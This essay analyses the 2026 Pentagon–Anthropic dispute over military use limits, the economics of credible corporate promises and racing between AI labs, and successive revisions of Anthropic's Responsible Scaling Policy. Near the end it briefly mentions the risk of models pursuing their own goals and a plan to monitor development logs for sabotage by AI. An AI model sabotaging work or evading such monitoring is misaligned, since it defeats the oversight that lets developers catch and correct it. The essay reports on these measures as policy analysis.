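On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one. FASCSA covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, gave both words their dictionary meanings. Manipulating a product can mean controlling it skilfully, so the manipulation need not be secret or malicious. The test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic cannot change a model once it is deployed, but this did not help its case, because the military will need new versions and Anthropic shapes their behaviour in training.

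The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for advocating AI regulation. Lin thought the refusal alone would not have led to the punishment. The private negotiations had stayed polite, the threat of a designation came only after the dispute reached the press, and Michael kept trying to make a deal afterwards. The email of 4 March is hard to reconcile with a sincere fear of sabotage, but it does not show that the Pentagon would have tolerated the limits if Anthropic had kept quiet about them.

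Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that the verbs surrounding "manipulate" in the law, such as "sabotage", point to deceptive and subversive acts, and that Congress did not mean to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

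Neither court has protected the use limits themselves. Lin's ruling restricts how the government can punish a company that insists on limits, but she stressed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers and may lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. If the D.C. Circuit's reading stands, a company that sells to the military with use restrictions risks losing the sale and, much worse, being excluded as a security threat.

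### What the refusal cost

The limits had not stopped any known military use before the dispute, so for two years they may have had no effect on Anthropic's business. They began to affect it when the Pentagon made their removal a condition of doing business, because Anthropic would presumably have signed if it had no such limits.

The contract's full $200 million would have been just over 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, but the retaliation threatened far more. Anthropic told Lin that if the measures took full effect, it could lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue. Judging by its later accounts, its first-quarter revenue was about $4.7 billion, so a loss of $2 billion would have equalled more than 40% of that quarter's sales.

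The company itself made these forecasts while seeking an injunction, and the injunction prevented anyone from testing them. The losses on record are smaller. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them. The D.C. Circuit's ruling may have renewed their worries. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reported that lawyers at Blank Rome were advising contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

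The refusal also brought in customers. Claude topped Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend, ahead of ChatGPT. In court, the government cited Anthropic's growing revenue and valuation as signs that the designation had done no harm. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after her injunction. The app's popularity also doesn't show that the refusal brought in as much revenue as it lost, since Anthropic depends mainly on business customers. Amodei accepted a serious risk, because he could not have known in February that a judge would step in within a month.

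### What rivals accepted

Hegseth told Amodei at their meeting that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly just accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic.

According to the extracts that OpenAI published from its agreement with the Pentagon, the Pentagon may use the company's models for all lawful purposes. But the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also kept control of its safeguards and supplied the models only through the cloud, which should make misuse easier to detect than on a network the company cannot reach.

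In an internal memo that leaked to the press, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, but the weapons clause does add little to existing rules. If the Pentagon relaxes its policy on human control, the contractual limit may loosen too. The surveillance clause looks stronger, although the word "intentionally" leaves room for data on Americans that an agency gathers while pursuing something else.

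OpenAI could argue that it got similar protections without a dispute and kept its influence. Anthropic's limits applied even to uses that the law allows, and the Pentagon objected to that.

### Should a seller limit an elected government?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Behind the rhetoric is a serious argument about democratic authority:

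1. In a democracy, elected leaders and the officials who answer to them decide how the armed forces fight and gather intelligence.
2. Legislatures and courts set the limits on what those officials may do.
3. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of the decision away from them.
4. Voters did not choose the supplier and cannot remove it.
5. A supplier to the military should therefore not forbid lawful uses.

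The Pentagon was also concerned that commanders need to know a system will work when soldiers depend on it. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call them in real time for permission to cross a red line. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But if Anthropic did propose such calls, the Pentagon had good reason to object, because it would be absurd for a military to have to phone a software company during a missile attack.

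Testing also cannot remove every doubt about a model. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But this is true of every large AI model, and the government conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in this respect than its competitors'.

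Defenders of freedom of contract reject the third premise. On their view, a supplier that declines to sell something leaves the government free to buy it elsewhere or build it. The Pentagon had agreed to Anthropic's limits and could let the agreement lapse if it no longer liked them. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues along these lines in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), saying that the ruling "undermines commercial contracting autonomy" and turns a law against foreign spying into a way to coerce suppliers.

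Some of the Pentagon's supporters accept part of this. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, agreed that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that a supplier on which military operations depend should not reserve control over lawful uses. This version of the objection is more persuasive, because the freedom-of-contract reply assumes that the buyer can buy elsewhere. If only two or three companies make models that are good enough, or if replacing one takes six months in wartime, a contractual restriction starts to work like a veto. If all of them imposed the same restriction, they would in effect be making defence policy.

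In February 2026 the Pentagon was not in that position, because rivals were willing to sell on its terms and Anthropic had offered to help with the transition. The objection therefore gave the Pentagon a good reason to change suppliers, but a poor one to forbid unrelated companies from dealing with Anthropic. Even when the government can't do without a supplier, it can use the Defense Production Act, a more direct remedy that would at least have required it to argue openly that it needed Claude.

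Amodei's argument about surveillance challenges the second premise. American agencies can buy location and browsing records from data brokers without a warrant, although they would often need one to demand the same records from a phone company. When analysts had to go through such records by hand, their limited time protected most people. A model could combine millions of records into a profile of almost anyone, and no legislature has specifically approved that. For autonomous weapons, the main American rule is a Pentagon directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban such weapons, and the Pentagon can revise it without asking Congress. In both areas, a use may be lawful only because no law has been made about it yet.

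A gap in the law does not oblige a company to help a customer use it. One objection is that Congress should close such gaps, since a company that does so by contract substitutes its own judgment for the public's. The next company might refuse for reasons that Anthropic's admirers would hate, such as opposition to arming an ally. But a private limit leaves Congress free to permit or forbid the practice and stops only one supplier, which makes it easier to justify but less effective.

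Amodei's argument about autonomous weapons has little to do with democratic authority. Manufacturers routinely tell customers what a product can't safely do, though they aren't elected either. The Pentagon might know better than Anthropic which risks are worth taking in a war, but Anthropic probably knows more about how Claude fails.

### Harder cases

Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese-controlled companies in 2025 was an active limit, because it ended business that the company already had. Much of the burden fell on Anthropic, which lost revenue. The rest fell on the customers, who had to find another model because of who owned them, though many had presumably done nothing wrong. The rule is relatively easy to enforce because ownership is easier to verify than intentions, although companies might still get around it through minority stakes or middlemen. Anthropic also had commercial reasons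 for the rule, which pleased officials in Washington for at least a few months and denied potential competitors a close look at its models.

The restricted release of Mythos in 2026 is harder to classify. Mythos was unusually good at finding security holes in software, which helps attackers as well as defenders. In April Anthropic announced that it would offer the model only to selected organisations for defensive work, under the name Project Glasswing. It briefed government agencies in advance and gave national security customers free help. The National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos that spring, while the Pentagon, its parent department, was defending the designation in court.

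Anthropic gave up sales, at least for a time, so the limit probably constrained its business. But if it lacked the computing power to serve everyone, it would have had to ration access anyway, and a model supposedly too dangerous to sell attracts a great deal of attention. The limit also disadvantaged outsiders. A small software company without access had to wait while larger ones repaired their products, although it would have been worse off if it and criminals had received the model on the same day.

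OpenAI's old military clause shows how little a broad prohibition may achieve. Its usage policy forbade "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when OpenAI removed those words but kept a ban on using its service to harm people or develop weapons. OpenAI said that it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work was beneficial, such as a cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Before the change, OpenAI had little military business to lose. The ban may have kept it from selling directly to the military, but its partner Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models under its own terms, pitched them to the Pentagon in October 2023, while the ban was in force.

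The change soon allowed OpenAI to take on military work. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, to improve defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. By then, a ban on all military work would have been expensive. The remaining ban on weapons is narrower than the earlier ban but matters more, because OpenAI now has customers who might want to break it.

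In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest and some resigned. In response, Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles in which it pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. That October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the required certifications. The pledge therefore probably influenced the decision, though Google might not have won the contract anyway. The Pentagon found other suppliers for both projects, so Google bore most of the cost.

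In February 2025 Google deleted its list of things it would not build. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that global competition for AI leadership had intensified and that democracies should lead AI development. They did not argue that AI weapons had become safer. Employees who had joined or stayed because of the pledge lost what they had been promised and had no vote on the change. Five months later the Pentagon awarded Google an agreement with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's.

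## What makes a company's promise credible

Google could delete its weapons pledge without anyone else's approval. In 2018 it announced its intentions, but it gave outsiders little reason to expect them to last once military work became more attractive.

### Intentions, predictions, policies and commitments

Suppose the head of an AI company tells her staff that it will never sell a model for tracking political dissidents. This is an intention, and she can drop it tomorrow. A journalist may write that the company will go on refusing such sales, but this is a prediction and binds nobody. Putting the ban in the usage policy gives employees a rule to apply in her absence, though she can still rewrite it. She makes a commitment only when she changes what happens if she breaks her word, for example by signing contracts that entitle every customer to a refund if the company ever makes such a sale.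 The commitment is credible if others can see that breaking it would leave the company worse off than keeping it.

Honesty is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a promise credible. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. A company that could not be sued would struggle to borrow money, because lenders would have no way to enforce its promise to repay.

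### Why a sincere promise may not last

The best plan to announce is not always the best plan to carry out, even for someone whose goals never change. Economists call this time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that does not want anyone to build houses on a flood plain. If people believed it would never build dams to protect them, they would live elsewhere. But once the houses are there, building dams is better than letting the houses flood. People know this, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams. Patents pose a similar problem. Inventors want the promise of a patent before they do the work, but once the invention exists, the public would gain if everybody could copy it.

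An AI company that promises to hold back a dangerous model can face the same problem. Suppose the promise brings in $6 billion in the first year by attracting cautious engineers and customers, and keeping the promise costs $4 billion in the third. Making and keeping the promise is worth $2 billion, so the company sincerely wants to do both. By the third year, however, it already has the $6 billion and can save $4 billion by releasing the model. If the engineers and customers foresee this, they stay away and the company gains nothing, whereas it would have gained $2 billion if it had been able to bind itself to keep the promise.

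Kydland and Prescott stressed that short-sightedness does not cause the problem. Even a policymaker who considers the whole future at every step may have no reason to care how people's expectations of today's decision affected what they did years ago. The problem can also arise without new information, and appointing wiser managers would not remove it.

### Ways of binding oneself

Schelling described several ways people can make themselves worse off if they break a promise. In his main example, a man would pay $20,000 for a house but wants to convince the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. He could make an enforceable bet with a third party that costs him $5,000 if he pays more. Similarly, an AI company could sign a contract to pay a university $500 million if it ever sells a model for tracking dissidents. Someone may pay the third party to cancel the bet, so Schelling suggested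 betting with many people, who are harder to buy off.

The house buyer could also send an agent whose instructions nobody can change in time. Similarly, an AI company could let an outside reviewer decide whether to release a model, using written criteria that the company's managers cannot overrule.

Leaders can also make a promise credible by staking their reputations on it in public. Union officials who persuade their members that $2 an hour is achievable will find it hard to accept $1.60. A chief executive who repeats a safety promise in every job interview puts herself in a similar position. This works only if people can see both the promise and what the company later does.

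A company can also make a promise credible by removing its own ability to break it. For example, a messaging service can't sell the contents of messages to advertisers if it encrypts them so that it can't read them. This is harder for an AI developer, because it can delete a dangerous model but usually still knows how to train another.

Vague terms weaken all of these devices. Schelling advised leaving as little room for judgment as possible and tying the penalty to visible acts, such as carrying a weapon rather than using it. If a company promises to stop when a model becomes "too dangerous", it can decide for itself what that means. Promising to stop if the model passes a named test is firmer, but the company may then worry more about the test than about the danger.

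Promises to customers are also weak because the customer can release the company from them. The Pentagon could have waived Anthropic's two red lines at any time. It would not have needed the consent of the Americans whom the ban on mass surveillance protected, because they were not parties to the contract.

The economist Oliver Williamson used the word "hostage" for an asset that one side loses if it backs out of a deal. In his model in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), a manufacturer orders a part that the supplier can make cheaply only with special tools. Say the tools cost $1 million and are useless for anything else, and making the part costs another $3 million. By the delivery date, the part is equally likely to be worth any amount from zero to $10 million to the manufacturer, which may cancel. The supplier has to charge $5 million to break even, because half the time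 it will receive nothing. If the manufacturer instead posts a $1 million bond, which the supplier keeps if the order is canceled, the price can fall to $4 million. The manufacturer's expected gain rises from $1.25 million to $1.45 million, even after accounting for the times it loses the bond.

A hostage works if the side that posts it values it more than what it could gain by betraying the other side, as Raub (2009) showed in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*. In his example, an employer pays for an employee's training and fears that the employee will take the new skills elsewhere. The employee can agree to repay part of the cost if he leaves early. If he buys a house near the office, that has a similar effect without a contract.

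The most valuable thing an AI company stands to lose by breaking a safety promise may be the engineers who joined because of it, since their knowledge is hard to replace. But they may stay anyway, because the pay is good or they have come to agree with the change.

### What a reputation is worth

A company that has posted no bond can still lose people's trust. Let v be what being trusted is worth to it each year, and g the one-off gain from breaking its promise. Assume that if it breaks the promise, it loses this trust permanently. The company values a dollar of next year's profit at d dollars today, where the discount factor d is between 0 and 1. If it keeps its word, it receives v next year, worth dv today, then v the year after, worth d²v, and so on. The total is

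dv + d²v + d³v + … = dv/(1 − d),

so the company keeps its word if

g ≤ dv/(1 − d).

Suppose v is $2 billion and d is 0.9. The company's reputation then acts as a bond of $18 billion, so the company would keep its promise if breaking it would gain $10 billion, but not if breaking it would gain $30 billion. If d is only 0.5, the bond shrinks to $2 billion, and the company would break its promise in both cases.

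The discount factor, d, reflects the company's chances of survival as well as its patience. If a company values next year's profit at 95 cents on the dollar and has a 95% chance of surviving the year, d is about 0.9. If its chance of survival falls to 53%, d falls to about 0.5. A promise that a company kept while it was comfortable is therefore weak evidence of what it will do when it is short of money.

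Concern for reputation is also less likely to hold a company to its promise when the gain from breaking it grows quickly. If that gain starts at $10 billion and doubles every year while trust is still worth $2 billion a year, the company keeps its promise this year and breaks it next year, when the gain reaches $20 billion. The promise may survive if the value of trust grows too, as it might for a company whose customers give it more and more of their work.

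Reputation is even less reliable when everybody knows when the relationship will end. In the final year there is no future trust to lose, so the company will break its promise. Because people expect this, the company has no trust to lose in the year before either, and so on back to the start. Williamson noted this difficulty in an earlier economic model of self-enforcing agreements, which therefore assumed an uncertain end date. AI companies may not know the date, but some of their leaders expect that whoever first automates AI research will gain a decisive lead. Anyone who believes this has less reason to protect a reputation for the years afterwards.

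The formula also assumes that people will notice a broken promise. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone finds out, the $18 billion bond deters no more than a $9 billion bond would, and the company gives in to the $10 billion temptation. The bond shrinks further if customers forgive the company or have nowhere else to go.

### When a rival may not hold back

Now suppose two AI firms compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each can either hold back a risky model or race. If they make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one races, it takes $80 billion and its rival gets $20 billion. Each firm that races also creates an independent 20% chance of a catastrophe that wipes out both firms' profits. A firm that races alone therefore expects 80% of $80 billion, or $64 billion, and its rival expects $16 billion. If both race, they have a 64% chance of avoiding a catastrophe,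 so each expects 64% of $50 billion, or $32 billion.

| Expected profit, $ billion | Firm B holds back | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A holds back | A 50, B 50 | A 16, B 64 |
| Firm A races | A 64, B 16 | A 32, B 32 |

Both firms would rather hold back and earn $50 billion each than race and earn $32 billion each. But A earns more by racing whether B holds back ($64 billion rather than $50 billion) or races ($32 billion rather than $16 billion). The same is true for B, so both race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the leading AI companies.

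Greater danger can make holding back the better choice. If each racing firm created a 50% chance of catastrophe, a firm that raced alone would earn only $40 billion, less than the $50 billion it would earn if both held back. Against a racing rival, however, it would still earn more by racing ($12.5 billion) than by holding back ($10 billion). Each firm would therefore do whatever it expected the other to do. Above 60%, holding back would be better even against a racing rival. But firms act on their own estimates of the danger, so one firm that thinks the danger is small can keep a race going.

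*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a more detailed model. Two firms continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the risk depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research. Permanent mutual restraint is unstable when the risk is low, and permanent racing is unstable when it is high. At levels in between, either can persist, but a firm can't bring about mutual restraint just by slowing down, because its rival may use the time to catch up and then keep racing. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety research is faster and firms are more patient. The firms in the model care only about profit, and restraint would also be easier to sustain if they cared about harm to the public.

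*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three companies, using illustrative numbers. The companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If they set a common pace to maximise their joint profits, the same progress takes 69 months and the risk is 6%. The risk figures follow from assumptions borrowed from a scenario and are not forecasts. The model shows why a pledge alone would not hold the companies to the common pace. Each would gain by speeding up, because it would keep all of the commercial advantage and bear only part of the added risk.

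### Promising alone, together or under a third party

An unconditional promise to hold back is the simplest to state and check. In the table, if A makes such a promise and keeps it, B races. The public benefits because the chance of a catastrophe falls from 36% to 20%, but A earns $16 billion instead of $32 billion, which makes the promise hard to keep.

A can instead promise to hold back for as long as B does. Suppose the two firms face the choice in the table every year. If B cheats, it gains an extra $14 billion in that year, but A then races too, and B loses $18 billion a year from then on. Even with a d of 0.5, those future losses are worth $18 billion today, so B keeps the agreement. If B can hide its cheating for two years, it gains $21 billion in today's money and its later losses are worth only $9 billion, so the agreement fails. (The calculation leaves out that a catastrophe would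 also destroy later years' profits, which strengthens the case for restraint.)

Conditional promises depend on how quickly each side can detect cheating and respond. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint becomes harder to sustain the longer firms can keep new models hidden before deploying them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the United States and China, arguing that a pause lasts only while each country still has time to answer a secret advance by the other. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic believes a meaningful pause would need several leading developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and to be able to verify that the others had stopped.

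Small steps can help rivals cooperate before they trust each other. In another of Schelling's examples, two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each fears that the other will cheat once the first gift is made. If they divide the money into many small gifts and take turns, neither risks more than one small gift. Two AI companies could likewise pause for two weeks at a time, each extending its pause only if the other has kept its side of the agreement. This would not work if two weeks were enough to gain a decisive lead.

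A third party can remove the firms' need to trust each other by penalizing racing. In the table, a firm gains $14 billion by racing instead of holding back if its rival holds back, and $16 billion if its rival races. A guaranteed penalty of $17 billion would make holding back the better choice in both cases. A government could impose the penalty by law, or a private body could hold deposits from both firms. Either would need to be able to detect violations and be willing to collect the penalty.

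More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked for this kind of help in July 2026, when they signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026). In September six companies signed a White House accord that commits them to safety controls and audits. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The accord sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

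A national government also can't bind foreign companies. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a Treasury official as saying "We can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause". The official is treating the race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, but it may not be one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that under certain conditions a moratorium on superintelligence is in a country's own interest. As with the two firms, much depends on how dangerous each side believes the race is.

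### The case against binding oneself

The most general objection to binding limits is that people learn, which is also the main reason to keep safety policies easy to amend. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) argued that all complex contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee everything that might happen.

A rigid rule can also force a company to do harm. Suppose a company promises never to change a medical model without a 90-day outside review, and then discovers that the model sometimes recommends a fatal dose. Its engineers could fix the fault in an hour. To keep its promise, the company must either leave the fault in place for 90 days or withdraw the model from hospitals that depend on it.

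Schelling warned that two sides can deadlock when both commit themselves. After the Pentagon's public ultimatum and Anthropic's public refusal, for example, each side would have lost face by giving way, no matter how close their negotiators were to a deal.

A penalty gives whoever would receive the money a reason to provoke a breach or invent one. Williamson illustrated this with a king who loves his two daughters equally and has to offer one as a hostage. He should send the ugly one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her. A company can also lose a bond through bad luck, just as the employee in Raub's training example might fall ill rather than leave for a better offer. This risk helps explain why people rarely put up very large bonds.

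A careless rival does not by itself make it harmful for a careful AI company to stop, although the hardest objection to answer is that stopping may hand that rival the lead. In the table, a firm that holds back reduces the total risk even though its rival races on. Stopping increases the risk only if the careful firm's presence makes its rival safer, for example because the rival copies its safeguards or because the careful firm would reach the most dangerous stage first if it continued and would handle it better. Gan's model gives another reason to doubt the objection, because when one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals also slow down, though only part of the way. Under other assumptions about the commercial prize, however, a small slowdown by one company makes its rivals speed up.

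### Binding rules that can still change

Narrow rules avoid some of these objections. A ban on selling models that choose human targets without a person's approval will face fewer unforeseen cases than a promise to avoid all harmful military work, and it leaves fewer terms to argue about. But a company can follow a narrow rule and still do something just as harmful that the rule does not mention.

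A company can also allow amendments but delay them, say for six months after it publishes its reasons. Many temptations pass sooner, because the customer buys elsewhere or the rival's lead disappears. The delay also gives staff and customers time to object or leave before the change takes effect. It does little against a temptation that lasts for years, and it would be dangerous in the hospital example. A sensible rule would therefore let the company tighten safeguards or fix faults at once and make it wait only before loosening them.

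If changing a rule requires the consent of an outsider who gains nothing from the change, the company can still correct mistakes but will find it harder to drop a rule just because it has become expensive. This directly addresses time inconsistency, since the outsider has no share in the money that tempts the company. However, the outsider may know less than the managers and rely on them for information. The safeguard may also be worth little if the managers can choose or dismiss the outsider.

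A company worried about careless rivals can make its promise to pause conditional on what they do. But some rival will nearly always be continuing, so a promise to pause "unless competitors continue" commits the company to very little. The promise is firmer if it names the competitors and the actions that would release the company, and if someone else decides whether those actions have occurred.

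### A checklist for durability

Five questions help to judge how long a promise is likely to last.

| Question | Weak answer | Stronger answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change it? | Managers whose pay depends on revenue | People who gain nothing from the change |
| How fast? | Overnight | After a notice period, with published reasons |
| With whose consent? | Nobody's | That of the people it protects, or someone independent acting for them |
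| At what cost? | A few days of bad publicity | A loss larger than the likely temptation |
| Who would notice? | Employees who may not speak publicly | Outsiders who can inspect the company and publish what they find |

Google's weapons pledge did badly on the first four criteria. Its deletion was easy to notice because the pledge was on a public web page. Breaking the pledge without deleting it would have been harder to notice, especially in classified work.

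A company that cannot easily change a promise may still ignore it, so making a promise hard to change does much less good if nobody would notice the company breaking it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examined how companies had carried out the pledges they made to the US government in 2023, and concluded that future pledges need clear definitions and ways for the public to verify them in order to influence what companies do.

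## Promises to hold back a model, and how they were rewritten

AI companies can guess which abilities would make a model dangerous, but not when a model will acquire them. In their frontier safety frameworks, they therefore promise that if a model can do X, they will not train or release further without safeguard Y. For instance, X might be helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. Y might be filters that block dangerous answers, plus enough security to keep thieves from copying the model.

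Such a promise barely restricts a company while no model can do X. A company can therefore make it early, and people who disagree about when the danger will arrive can still agree on what should happen when it does. The promise restricts the company much more if a model can do X before Y is ready. If its filters are four months late, for example, the company must hold the model back for four months while its rivals carry on. Whether it waits depends on how it tests for X, how precisely it has defined Y, and who can rewrite the promise in the meantime.

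### The first version

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI. The RSP sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered harmless systems such as a chess program, and ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time. A model reached ASL-3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than a search engine or textbook would, or could act on its own to a limited degree. Each level had required safeguards. Anthropic left ASL-4 and beyond largely undefined because it did not yet know what such models would need.

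Based on these levels, Anthropic promised that if a model reached the next level before the safeguards were ready, it would stop training or releasing until they were. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but its computing contracts have since made that harder. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

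The promise was weaker than it sounded because Anthropic's board could change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust and publishing the new text. Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

### Versions 2.0 to 2.2

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced much of the detail in the first version of its safety policy with general requirements. It stopped fixing its tests in advance and required its staff to argue, from whatever evidence seemed best, that a model was still far enough from a dangerous ability. A model that could copy itself and survive without human help now triggered only further tests, where before it had automatically triggered stricter safeguards. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI research.

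Anthropic explained that testing methods were changing too fast for fixed rules. It also admitted to several lapses under the old rules. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. The first version of the policy had required tests to have a safety margin, so that they would give warning before a model had grown sixfold in effective computing power. In one area, Anthropic had never designed its tests to establish that margin. It judged the added risk minimal and dropped the fixed figure.

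The most important change for the pause was in a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would press the US government to act. The exception had widened from an extreme emergency to a situation that could easily arise in ordinary competition. Anthropic did not list this among the version's most notable changes.

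Version 2.1 of Anthropic's safety policy, from March 2025, split the threshold for AI research in two. A model would pass the lower threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below.

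On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of people getting past the filters, rather than from an employee stealing the model. That may well be right, and a company often discovers that a requirement is badly designed only when it has to meet it. But Anthropic narrowed this requirement eight days before it would have applied, when the company activated ASL-3 for the first time with the release of Claude Opus 4.

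### Version 3.0 and its predecessor

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to the lower threshold for AI research. On 10 February the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. If a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 24 February it published a completely rewritten policy without that threshold.

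| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | No training or release unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | A public explanation of whether the benefits justify the risk |
| AI research | One threshold for replacing a junior researcher, another for dramatic acceleration | One threshold, for squeezing two years of progress into one |
| Security against theft by governments | Required at higher levels | Recommended to the whole industry |
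| Careless rivals | Anthropic starts from strict safeguards and may relax them | Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards and tightens them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |
| Reports | On a model's abilities and safeguards | On overall risk, including that from some unreleased models |

Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. It gave up promises about safeguards for more capable models in the future.

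Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists in one column what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals, and in another what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two are similar for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections and expects them to meet the industry standard. For models that could help a well-resourced team create a new kind of weapon, Anthropic will apply similar protections to more topics and share warnings with policymakers, but it recommends tougher measures for the industry, probably including security good enough to stop most governments from stealing the model.

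Anthropic's promises fall furthest short of what it thinks safety requires for AI that can automate research, the kind it considers most dangerous. It plans to record all critical activity in its AI development, have AI search the records for signs of sabotage, and fund ambitious security research. But it recommends that developers show that nobody, including their own chief executives, could use the model to cause a catastrophe.

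The Frontier Safety Roadmap is supposed to narrow this gap. Anthropic grades its own progress towards the roadmap's goals, but states that they are not "hard commitments". It promises only to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal in response to missing it. By April 2026 it had launched its planned security projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it has to explain why it is going ahead despite the remaining risk. It may find that AI in general is creating a high level of risk and continue anyway, on the grounds that its own models add little to what rivals are already doing. If this argument from marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee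 in charge of the policy, approve it and tell the board and the trustees afterwards.

Anthropic must get an outside review of any report that covers a model past the AI research threshold if the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their criticisms. But Anthropic decides whether a model has passed the threshold. Williams and Freund concluded that the company will be "grading its own homework" until outside review becomes routine.

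Appendix A of the policy contains what is left of the promise to pause. Anthropic promises to delay development or release in two situations, both involving models past the AI research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it believes it has lost its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good. If a competitor only adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay development or release.

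Neither promise to delay applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most. Uncertainty also counts against pausing, because Anthropic must have clear or strong evidence about companies that keep their work secret, and it decides for itself whether that evidence is good enough.

### What can still stop a release

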